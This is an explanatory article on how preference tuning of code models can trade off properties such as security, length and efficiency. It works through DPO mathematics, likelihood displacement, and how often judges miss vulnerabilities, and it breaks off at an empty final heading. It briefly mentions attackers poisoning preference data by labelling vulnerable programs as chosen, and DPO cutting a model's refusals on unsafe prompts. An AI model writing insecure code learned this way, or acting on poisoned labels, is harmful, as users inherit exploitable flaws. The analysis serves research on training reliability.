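# Side effects of preference tuning in code models: insecure code, bloated code and trade-offs between code properties

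## What is a preference-tuned code model, and when are its training signals mixed?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Given a task in words, it produces a program one token (a word fragment or a symbol) at a time. Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which developers either show the model pairs of programs for the same task, with one marked as better, or score the model's own programs and reward the high-scoring ones. The better program may be more correct, faster, shorter, cleaner or harder to attack, but a training signal usually measures only one or two of these properties. Because the model learns from whole programs, which have all of these properties, tuning for one (the target property) can also change others. These other changes are side effects.

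Researchers seldom look for such changes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality dimension other than the one they aimed to improve.

### From pretraining to preferences

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text and source code, both good and bad. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a coding assistant ought to know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but when it writes its own code, it should favour the best code it has seen, which may be rare.

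Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect tasks with good solutions and train the model to imitate them by raising the probability of every token in each solution. The model never sees a program labelled as bad. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the consequence in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, where SFT on correct programs raised the probability of both those programs and undesirable ones. Preference tuning adds a rejected program or a low score to compare with the chosen program. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by preference tuning as the typical way to improve a code model.

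Training pipelines for released models are more complicated than this. Qwen (2026) describes training its coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, through further pretraining on code, then SFT, then specialist versions of the model, some of which went through reinforcement learning, and finally distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce what the specialists do. Preference judgements are already used at the SFT stage, where a trained judge model compares every pair among several candidate answers against a checklist that includes factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. The resulting ranking shapes the fine-tuning data. Later, unit tests supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The model therefore received training signals about both style and passing tests, but at different stages.

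### Three routes from judgements to a tuned model

The oldest method of preference tuning uses a reward model, a second model that learns to score programs. Labellers compare pairs of programs, and the reward model learns to score the chosen program above the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the code model then generates programs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) observe in *Themis* that developers of code models mostly avoid reward models and base rewards on running the program instead. They consider this too narrow, since a test can only score code that is self-contained and ready to run. They collected more than 350,000 code preference pairs under five criteria (functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, security) and trained reward models on them.

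The second route also uses reinforcement learning but computes the reward. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) uses about the simplest version. At each training step, the model wrote 16 C++ programs for each of 64 problems, and a program received a reward of 1 if it got full credit when compiled and run, and 0 otherwise. A convoluted program that passes gets the same reward as an elegant one. Other designs reward more than passing. The reward in *RLPF* (2026) includes a bonus for running faster than a baseline program and another for matching or beating a reference solution. Rewards can also use static analysers, tools that look for flaws in code without running it. Kadam lists these among the signal sources in this literature, along with compilers and profilers.

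The third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence on side effects comes from models tuned with DPO, so it is worth examining its loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the reward-model route. Suppose that every program $y$ for a task $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller preferring one program to another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). Suppose also that the aim is to earn a high score without straying far from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference tuning. The best possible model under those conditions has a known form:

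$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to program $y$ for task $x$, $\beta$ is the price of straying, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both programs in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, and write $\rho(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which tuning has so far changed the probability of a program. The loss on one preference pair is then:

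$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(x,y_w)-\log\rho(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen program, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all preference pairs. The loss on a pair falls as the chosen program becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was when tuning began. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have a larger effect on its updates than pairs it already ranks correctly.

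The loss thus measures the tuned model's changes from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much they count. At the start the two models are identical and the loss on any pair is 0.693. If tuning then doubles the probability of the chosen program and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.405 with $\beta=0.5$ but only to 0.626 with $\beta=0.1$. With the lower $\beta$, moving much further from the reference model can still reduce the loss considerably, so the model tends to drift more. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as an implicit constraint on drift, built into the loss through the reference model.

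Two features of the formula matter for side effects. It rewards only the gap between the two programs' probabilities, so the chosen program can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. Its inputs also include the task and both programs, but not the reason for the choice.

### Six properties and their measures

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) tuned models separately for six code properties. The way they built the preference pairs for each property shows what its name means in practice.

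| Property | Usual measure | Chosen and rejected program in Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the program does what the task asks | Tests | Highest and lowest score in a ranking based on tests |
| Security: the program has no flaw that an attacker can exploit | Static analysers, or actual exploits | A program without a vulnerability and a variant with one |
| Smells: patterns that work but suggest deeper design problems | Linters such as Pylint, which count rule violations | A smell-free program and one with a given smell |
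| Efficiency: the program uses little time and computing power | Run time or CPU instruction counts | Fewest and most instructions |
| Complexity: the number of independent paths through the code | Cyclomatic complexity, which counts those paths | Lowest and highest count |
| Conciseness: the program is short | Length in tokens | Shortest and longest |

Kadam groups code smells and complexity under maintainability and treats correctness as a control, because a technique that breaks code has not improved it. All these measures are proxies with known weaknesses, but training signals and evaluations rely on them.

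Test results are usually reported as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. The standard estimate is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, where $n$ is the number of programs sampled and $c$ is the number that pass. Yin and colleagues adapt this metric to other properties. Their Concise@5, for instance, counts a program only if it passes all tests and is shorter than a baseline solution. They also report a conciseness rate, the share of passing programs that are short. A model that solves fewer tasks, but with short programs, can score well on the conciseness rate and badly on Concise@5.

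Security and speed need extra care to measure. Analysers sort their findings by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaw types, while newer benchmarks run attacks against the finished program. The functional-and-secure rate, the share of programs that pass their tests and also resist the attacks, is more informative than security alone because a program that does nothing is secure. Run time is a noisy measure of speed. Kadam cites measurements from the WEDGE study in which run time varied by 12% from run to run, while instruction counts varied by 0.03%. Because of this noise, *SkelDPO* (2026), which builds its pairs from run times, executes each candidate 50 times and treats a timing as stable only if the standard deviation is below 1% of the mean.

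### One task, two passing programs

The properties can conflict, as in this invented example. The task is to return the text of a file from a folder of user uploads, given the file's name.

```python
from pathlib import Path
UPLOADS = Path("/srv/uploads")

# Program A
def read_upload(name):
    return (UPLOADS / name).read_text()

# Program B
def read_upload(name):
    root = UPLOADS.resolve()
    path = (root / name).resolve()
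    if not path.is_relative_to(root):
        raise ValueError("file is outside the upload folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

If the tests request only ordinary files, both programs pass. Program A is more concise, with two lines against six, and less complex, with one execution path against two. It is also more efficient, since B does extra work to resolve the file paths, though run-time measurements might be too noisy to show the difference. A linter would probably report the same problems in both, such as missing documentation. But Program B is more secure. If a visitor requests `../../etc/passwd`, Program A returns a system file from outside the folder, a flaw known as path traversal (CWE-22), while Program B refuses the request.

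Three of the six properties favour A, one favours B, and the other two are tied. If the tests included one hostile file name, correctness would also favour B. A person would probably ask where the function is going to run, but a preference pair doesn't allow for that question.

### How signals become mixed

Training signals are mixed when they reward different properties or rank the same programs differently. This can happen in three ways.

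Developers may pool pairs for different properties in one dataset. For *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues combined 93,000 correctness samples with 21,000 efficiency samples and ran DPO on them all. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,000 instructions, 2,000 for each of five preferences (instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, style). GPT-3.5 scored the answers to each instruction only on the preference assigned to it, and the scores were used to form pairs for DPO. Pooling need not cause a conflict, since the fast program is often just as correct as the slow one. When two properties do conflict, DPO can strongly favor the one that wins more of the comparisons. Suppose a pool contains the upload pair four times, with A chosen three times for brevity and B chosen once for security. The loss on those pairs is lowest when the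 odds of A against B are $3^{1/\beta}$ times what they were in the reference model, or about 59,000 times at $\beta=0.1$. If the labels were evenly split, the loss would be lowest at the reference model's odds. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but the calculation shows that an uneven pool pushes the model toward the majority preference. Each sample in CodeDPO has its own task, so any conflict there would be between habits learned on different tasks.

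A partial remedy is to state the criterion for comparing the programs in each pair. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, trained judge models that receive the task, the two programs and a statement of the criterion. When they left that statement empty, the accuracy of a judge built on Mistral Nemo fell from 95.2% to 82.6% on security pairs and from 68.8% to 64.5% on efficiency pairs, but rose slightly on correctness pairs. Without a stated criterion, the judge seems to have favored something closer to correctness. CodeDPO's samples contain a task and two programs but no criterion.

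Judges may also disagree about the same pair. Liu and colleagues had 18 developers compare pairs of solutions to 309 programming tasks, with three judgements per pair, and asked which solution they would use. Only 145 pairs remained after ties and conflicting preferences were excluded, though the number of ties is not separated from the number of conflicts. The researchers note that the two programs sometimes had different strengths, and that the human choice was then one reasonable judgement among several. Dropping such pairs makes the data more consistent, but it may also remove the cases in which one property has to be traded for another.

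Signals can also be mixed because a label for one property happens to correlate with another. This kind is the hardest to spot, because nobody disagrees and the dataset has a single purpose. For conciseness, Yin and colleagues paired the shortest and longest passing programs for each of 3,349 problems, without controlling for other differences. If the longer programs in such a set tend to be the ones that validate their input, preferring the shorter program partly means preferring the one without checks, and DPO cannot separate the two preferences. Only measuring the second property can show how often this happens in a given dataset. Some properties overlap almost inherently. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics added little information after controlling for size, so a preference for simple code may be largely a preference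 for short code. The correlation can also favor longer output. Another study in Kadam's review found that much of the apparent improvement in reward models for ordinary text came from longer answers, though nobody had tested this directly on code quality.

The side effects discussed here appear even when everyone has labelled the programs honestly. An attacker can also corrupt preference data on purpose, for example by marking vulnerable programs as chosen, but that is a different problem with its own defences, and Kadam's review also leaves out studies of attacks on models.

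## How can rewarding one property of code change another?

A preference label marks a whole program as better, so training rewards everything that distinguishes the chosen program from the rejected one. A property that nobody scored can change because it tends to accompany the scored one in the data, or because different labels favour different properties. It can also change because training moves probability onto programs that appear in no pair, or because the tokens that matter make up a tiny part of the loss. These mechanisms can act together, and researchers can rarely tell from a finished model which of them caused a given change.

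### Properties that occur together

Suppose the shorter program wins in each of 100 preference pairs. In 40 pairs, only the longer program has an input check, and in 10, only the shorter one does. The other 50 pairs do not differ in this respect. Although the labels are based only on length, they favor the unchecked program in 40 of the 50 pairs where checking differs, so they also act as a signal against input checks.

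One might hope that a model which picks up on length would then leave the check alone. A small calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose a scorer gives a program $b$ points for being the shorter of the two and $c$ points for having the check. Training fits both numbers to the 100 pairs with the logistic loss $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the chosen program's lead in points. The total loss is:

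$$50\,\ell(b)+40\,\ell(b-c)+10\,\ell(b+c)$$

If the scorer has no access to length, $b$ is zero and the best value of $c$ is $-\log 4$, so a program with the check should lose to one without it four times out of five. If the scorer can use length, $b$ keeps growing, because length predicts every label, and $c$ settles near $-\log 2$. Between two programs of equal length, this scorer still favours the unchecked one by 2 to 1. This smaller bias remains because the loss never quite reaches zero, and penalising the check reduces the remaining loss.

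A code model can draw on far more than two features, so the figures indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. Balancing the pairs might remove the effect, since the best value of $c$ is zero with 25 pairs each way instead of 40 and 10. However, someone has to know about the check to balance the pairs.

A habit learned on some tasks can also spread to others. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) analyse how a training step on one example changes a model's output on another. The effect is larger when the two examples are more similar, as measured by the model's gradients. In their simplest demonstration, training an image classifier on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability of the label 4 for similar-looking images of other digits. When they fine-tuned chat models, the chosen answer to one question became more probable as an answer to a different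 question. By the same logic, a code model that learns to omit path checks in file-handling exercises may omit them in tasks that no preference pair covered.

Evidence from code models suggests that tuning for security can change other properties of code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes several models tuned on 9,987 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs written by GPT-4o. In the tuned models' errors, the researchers found extra try-except blocks, and wrapper functions where a simpler call would have worked. They also had GPT-4o revise the secure programs in response to findings from static analysers. Three rounds of revision instead of one lowered the share of supposedly secure programs that still had a flaw from 12.7% to 9.4%, but the programs became over-engineered. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, reached 36.5% pass@1 on ordinary tasks after training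 on the programs revised three times, compared with 38.9% after training on those revised once.

Elaborate code evidently tended to be labeled "secure" in the data. Still, the gap in pass@1 is small, and the researchers did not count how often the chosen program was the more elaborate one. A direct test would vary how often this happens, keep the security labels fixed and measure the effect.

### Labels that disagree

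Now suppose that labellers compare the same two programs, A and B, many times, and that a share $p$ of the labels favours A. The DPO loss then has an exact optimum, the one behind the 59,000-fold shift in the odds of the two upload programs. Let $h$ be the logarithm of the factor by which tuning has changed the odds of A against B:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)/\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

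A label for A adds $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ to the loss and a label for B adds $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$. The average loss and its slope are therefore:

$$L(h)=-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad \frac{dL}{dh}=\beta\,\big[\sigma(\beta h)-p\big]$$

The quantity $\sigma(\beta h)$ is the win rate for A that the tuned model implies. While it is below $p$, training raises the odds of A, and while it is above $p$, training lowers them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same rule for the general case: DPO makes a response more probable when its true win rate exceeds the implied one. The optimum is where the two are equal, and there the odds have changed by the factor

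$$e^{h}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With 70% of the labels for A, this factor is about 4,780 at $\beta=0.1$ and 5.4 at $\beta=0.5$. The exponent $1/\beta$ turns a moderate majority into a landslide, as these illustrative values show:

| Share of labels for A | Change in the odds of A, $\beta=0.1$ | Change in the odds of A, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 1 | × 1 |
| 55% | × 7.4 | × 1.5 |
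| 60% | × 58 | × 2.3 |
| 70% | × 4,780 | × 5.4 |
| 90% | × 3.5 billion | × 81 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

In the upload example, A was the shorter program and B the more secure one. If 30% of the labels favour B and the reference model wrote the two equally often, the optimal model at $\beta=0.1$ writes B about once in 4,800 attempts, so the security labels have almost no effect on the output. The model would write B 30% of the time only at $\beta=1$, but a $\beta$ that high also limits how far the model moves toward the preferred program where labellers agree. Any method that treats the minority labels as noise and reduces their weight would weaken the security signal further.

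The bottom row of the table is the usual case, because most datasets have one label per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that when labels are unanimous, the reference model no longer constrains the policy. The best policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. A few labels can be unanimous by chance, even when developers disagree. If 80% of developers would choose A and a researcher asks three of them, all three will choose A about half the time.

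Their alternative, IPO, weighs preference probabilities, instead of their log-odds, against the penalty for straying. If two programs are sampled equally often, IPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred one by $e^{(p-0.5)/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, this factor is 7.4 for a 70% majority and 148 for a unanimous preference, so a minority label keeps some influence. The researchers compared IPO with DPO on simple artificial choice problems, not on code.

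The DPO result assumes that the conflicting labels concern the same pair of programs, that there are unlimited labels in fixed proportions, and that the policy can set the odds of these two programs without changing anything else. Real training meets none of these assumptions. In a pooled dataset, the brevity and security labels usually belong to different tasks. If the task descriptions indicate which property matters, for example by mentioning uploads from the public, a model can learn both preferences. Otherwise, training averages the labels roughly as the formula describes, but early stopping and shared weights keep the odds from moving nearly as far.

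For code models, the amplification of a majority has therefore been derived but not measured. The closest evidence concerns wrong labels. Before any revision, 37.4% of the "secure" programs in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* still had a flaw, and after StarCoder2 trained on them, static analysers found a security issue in 30.7% of the programs it wrote. One round of revision reduced the share of flawed "secure" programs to 12.7%, and training on the revised set left issues in 11.4% of the model's programs. Removing the pairs that were still flawed did not improve this further (11.7%), which fits the idea that a small minority of bad labels has little effect. However, 37.4% is also a minority, and the idealised formula would not predict its large effect. The comparison is also an imperfect test because revision changed the programs themselves and the tuning method was a variant with extra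 terms.

### Probability that moves outside the pair

Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of the programs a model could write, and the DPO loss places no direct limit on the rest. Yin, Ni and Yang (2026), in *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation*, the published version of the six-property study, illustrate this with three possible responses and a single preference pair:

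| Model | Program 1 (chosen) | Program 2 (rejected) | Program 3 (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of programs 1 and 2. Once program 2 has a probability of zero, that ratio is infinite and the loss is zero, even though program 1, the chosen program, has become less probable than it was at the start. The probability that both programs lost has moved to program 3, which was not part of any comparison. The SFT loss, by contrast, reaches zero only when program 1 has all the probability.

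The example proves that DPO permits this outcome, not that DPO causes it. A model that gave program 1 a probability of 1 would also have zero DPO loss. Which outcome occurs depends on the path that training takes. Ren and Sutherland identify what they call the squeezing effect as one reason why that path may lead away from the chosen program.

A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. When training pushes down one output, the gradient lowers that output's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability $\pi_k$:

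$$\Delta z_k=\eta\,\pi_k\ \text{ for the other outputs},\qquad \Delta z_{\text{rejected}}=-\eta\,(1-\pi_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The output that was already most probable gets the largest boost. If we treat the three programs above as single outputs and push down only program 2, with $\eta=1$, the probabilities change from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to about 0.31, 0.07 and 0.62, so program 3 gains nearly everything that program 2 loses. If the model starts out more lopsided, with 0.15 for the chosen program, 0.05 for the rejected one and 0.80 for the third, the same push gives about 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. The chosen program loses about 40% of its probability, although nothing pushed it down directly.

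Ren and Sutherland prove that the effect exists in logistic regression models. They find that it is strongest in this second case, when one output is much more probable than the others and the rejected response was already improbable. Both conditions are common in preference tuning. Pretrained models concentrate their probability on a few tokens, and if another model or a person wrote the pairs, the model being trained was unlikely to write the rejected program. Sampling the pairs from the model itself reduces the problem.

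DPO also pushes the chosen program up. With three single outputs, this push exactly cancels the boost to program 3, and the chosen program gains. Whole programs behave differently. After the first token where two programs differ, each continues from its own prefix, so DPO pushes down the rejected program's later tokens without a matching upward push in the same context. Because the model uses the same weights in every context, these updates can also affect the chosen program and others.

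Ren and Sutherland trained chat models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO, and every chosen, rejected or reworded answer they tracked became less probable during training. To find where the probability had gone, they also tracked the model's most probable token at each position of an answer. The summed log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data).

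Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, give another explanation for the fall in the chosen response's probability, which they call likelihood displacement. They reproduced it by training OLMo-1B, a small language model, on a single prompt to prefer the one-token answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. According to their theory, the more similar the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses are, the more the chosen one's probability tends to fall. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In a test on unsafe prompts, DPO training meant to encourage refusals cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar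 responses from the training data prevented this.

*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that chosen and rejected programs often share most of their tokens. This similarity keeps other properties from correlating with the label the way the check did in the 100 pairs. But Razin and colleagues predict the most displacement for such pairs. Their experiments used chat data, so it is an open question whether the theory carries over to code and, if so, how far a dataset builder has to trade one problem for the other.

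The displacement occurs in code models. Yin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,500 preference pairs sampled from their correctness and efficiency data, and recorded the average log-probability of several kinds of program every 100 updates. SFT steadily raised the log-probability of the chosen programs. DPO lowered it for every kind of program they tracked, most of all for the rejected ones, while the model's own top choice became more likely. The chosen programs became less likely even when DPO followed SFT.

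Whether this is harmful depends on the property and on which program gains probability. Yin and colleagues argue that, for correctness, a chosen program that passes every test is already as good as it can be, so moving probability away from it has no benefit and may favour a program that fails. For efficiency, the chosen program is only the fastest one found. If the model's most likely program is faster, shifting probability to it improves the result, whereas SFT alone would have tied the model to the slower program. The researchers based their hypothesis about when to use each method on this distinction and tested it on all six properties.

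The squeezing effect strengthens whatever the model was already most likely to write, whether or not it is fast, so any speed gain from it depends partly on luck. In the efficiency experiment, the researchers tracked programs faster than the chosen ones, and DPO made those less probable too. Squeezing may also make code less secure, even when the labels concern only speed. For example, if the reference model usually opens files without checking the path, it may do so more often after tuning. The probability curves cannot confirm this because they do not show whether the programs that gained probability were secure.

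One proposed remedy for the squeezing effect does not suit code well. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned their models on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. They justify the method by noting that both answers in their datasets were reasonably good, but a vulnerable program is not. If DPO failed to undo the extra training completely, the model would have learned the flaw. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which also traces the squeezing effect to the push against rejected answers, proposes changing the optimiser instead. Its method discourages movement in directions where the loss curves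 sharply, and it does not require training on the rejected programs as if they were good.

### A few decisive tokens in a long program

A small part of a program may determine its quality, and security shows this most clearly. In the file-upload example, the protection depends on one condition, which checks whether the resolved path is inside the upload folder. But the preference label applies to every token of both functions.

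The DPO loss compares the total log-probabilities of the two programs. The programs share every token before their first difference, so those tokens cancel out. Every token after that point can affect the loss, including those that differ for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose that 5 tokens decide whether a program is vulnerable and another 95 differ only because of variable names, comments and layout. Training can widen the gap in log-probability by 10 by shifting each of the 5 decisive tokens by 2, which is a factor of 7.4 in probability. It can instead shift only the 95 incidental tokens, each by about 0.105, or 11% in probability. At $\beta=0.1$, either change reduces the loss on the pair from 0.693 to 0.313. If all 100 tokens shifted equally, the decisive ones would account for 5% of the total shift.

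Such training may improve the target property only slightly while teaching the model the incidental style of the chosen programs. A model might learn to resolve paths and raise errors, as the safe upload function does, but still get the condition wrong, which would make its code longer without making it safer. Dilution can also protect a property. When the labels reward speed, an accidental signal against a five-token security check is as weak as a deliberate signal in favour of it would be.

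Measurements on code models agree with this account. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* compares four models on Security Eval, a benchmark of prompts that tend to elicit vulnerable code. SFT on the secure programs cut the share of StarCoder2's programs with a security issue from 56.3% to 31.6%. DPO on the same data gave 31.8%, and it was also within two percentage points of SFT for the other three models. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and averages over the length of the program, gave 32.0% for StarCoder2. Restricting the SimPO loss to the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs in each pair lowered the share to 8.0%.

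Part of this large effect may be spurious. The model trained this way also solved fewer ordinary tasks (27.4% pass@1, against 38.3% with SimPO), and the researchers report that such training can lead to incoherent code, in which an analyser may find nothing to flag. Their full method adds an SFT term for the remaining tokens, which restored pass@1 to 38.9% with 11.4% of programs insecure. The confined loss also covers every token that differs, including renamed variables and reworded comments that don't affect security. The experiment therefore indicates that shared tokens weaken the signal, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining signal comes from such changes.

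## Do human and model judges miss vulnerabilities and favour longer code?

Preference tuning uses labels that can reflect only what the judge noticed, whether that judge is a developer, a language model or a reward model. Developers who compare a vulnerable program with its fix usually notice no difference in security. Language models usually identify the difference when the prompt specifies what to look for, at least for the kinds of flaw that static analysers can find. There is strong evidence that judges of ordinary text favour longer answers, but much weaker evidence that judges of code favour longer programs.

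### Why developers overlook vulnerabilities

The most useful measurements come from CodePrefBench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built alongside CodeFavor, their method for training judge models. Of its 1,364 pairs of programs, 145 are pairs where developers agreed on which solution they would use. In the other 1,219, a test or a tool determines which program is better. For correctness, the researchers paired a human-written solution with a model's solution that fails a test. For efficiency, they paired correct solutions that need different numbers of CPU instructions. For security, they took Python code in which analysers had found a vulnerability, had GPT-4o repair it, and ran the analysers again to confirm the repair. They removed the comments from all of these programs.

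Three developers judged each pair and the majority decided. An undecided pair counted as half right, which makes the security score look worse than the developers' actual choices:

| Property | Pairs | Developers' score | Undecided pairs | Correct choices among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

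(The last column is calculated from the other figures.) Developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program. They called about 153 of the 207 security pairs equally secure and chose correctly in roughly 47 of the remaining 54. Those 54 were presumably the obvious cases, so the 87% accuracy on them is weak evidence of how developers would have done on the rest.

Correctness is easier to judge because a developer can run the program. The annotators noted that manual testing helps with correctness, while efficiency and security require specialist knowledge. A vulnerable program behaves properly on ordinary inputs, as Program A did with ordinary file names in the upload example, so running it won't expose the flaw to a developer who has not already thought of the attack. Developers spent about 9 minutes on each efficiency or security pair, compared with 6.8 on each correctness pair, but the extra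 time did not help much. They were also unaware of what they were missing, since none of them reported low confidence in a security judgement. The 18 annotators were general programmers. Security specialists might well do better, but they are expensive, and even three ordinary developers cost $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage.

When developers overlook a vulnerability, the effect on the training data depends on the question they were asked. If it was "which is more secure?", the pair is a tie and the dataset builder drops it. If it was "which would you use?", they pick a program for some other reason, and that reason also decides the security label. Suppose that the fix is always the longer program, and that developers choose as they did in CodePrefBench but break every tie by taking the shorter one. About 77% of the labels would then favour the vulnerable program. If developers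 with the same knowledge of security broke ties by taking the longer one, about 97% would favour the fix.

### What model judges notice

Language models showed the opposite pattern on the same pairs. Llama-3.1-405B scored 68.9% on correctness, 78.3% on efficiency and 99.0% on security, and Mistral Large 2 scored 65.8%, 81.2% and 99.5%. Both models date from 2024, and their successors are probably better at correctness. The gap between correctness and security makes sense, because a judge that only reads the code cannot run it to find a subtle bug but can recognise a dangerous call it saw many times in training.

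The security scores somewhat overstate how well the models judge security. The set contains only vulnerabilities that an analyser found, and Paul and colleagues point out that analysers mostly match surface patterns and miss flaws that depend on other parts of the system or on what happens at run time. A judge could also have chosen correctly by recognising the style of a GPT-4o repair rather than the flaw itself. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3% and Gemma-2-9B only 52.7%, mainly because they often called the two programs equally insecure when the prompt required them to choose one.

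The wording of the question also affected accuracy. A blank criterion lowered the security accuracy of the judge built on Mistral-7B from 91.8% to 73.9%, a larger drop than for the judge built on Mistral Nemo. With a generic criterion instead, the Mistral-7B judge returned to 91.8% and the Mistral Nemo judge reached 92.3%, close to its usual 95.2%. So a judge of this kind can detect vulnerabilities without the word "security" in the criterion, as long as something in the prompt directs it to assess more than whether the code seems to work.

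CodeFavor trains its judges on pairs of programs in which one improves on the other. About 21,000 pairs come from Python commits. Llama-3-70B-Instruct explains each change, discards trivial ones, and rewrites the code before and after the commit as a pair with a task and a criterion. For another 42,000 pairs, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct drafts a program, and the 70B model criticises it and writes a revision, which is labelled as the preferred program. A judge trained this way misses the flaws that its critic misses. When the 8B model criticised its own drafts, it accepted 27.2% of them as good enough, compared with 17.9% for the larger critic, and the resulting judge's accuracy on security fell from 95.7% to 87.0%.

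Reward models matter more directly for tuning, because their scores steer the code model at every step. Paul and colleagues tested more than 45 of them on about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. Here are some of the results, with 50% being what a coin toss would achieve:

| Reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B, built for code | 73.7% | 49.6% |
| AceCodeRM-7B, built for code | 82.5% | 57.6% |
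| Athene-RM-70B, general-purpose | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on correctness pairs only | 90.3% | 75.6% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on security pairs only | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on all five criteria | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| Themis-RM-32B, trained on all five criteria | 94.3% | 94.6% |

AceCodeRM-32B was built for code but would be useless as a guide to security. Athene-RM-70B had the best security score of the existing models. Comparing the three 8B versions of Themis, the researchers' own model, shows where the improvement comes from. The version trained only on correctness already judges security fairly well, perhaps because, as the researchers note, other kinds of improvement often come with functional changes. The version trained on all five criteria judges security better than the one trained on security alone. These preferences therefore seem to help one another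 in a judge, but the same may not be true of a model that writes code.

The test gives the Themis models an advantage. Roughly three quarters of its security pairs come from GitHub commits that the researchers mined with the same procedure as much of the training data, though from different repositories and later dates. This is less of a problem when comparing two versions of the same model. An 8B model trained without any statement of the criterion still scored 91.9% on security, barely below the 93.3% of the full version. By contrast, CodeFavor's judges did worse with a blank criterion because they had been trained to rely on one. Accuracy on security seems to depend on whether the training data included security pairs and whether the judge is used in the way it was trained.

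### Does an untuned model prefer the vulnerable version?

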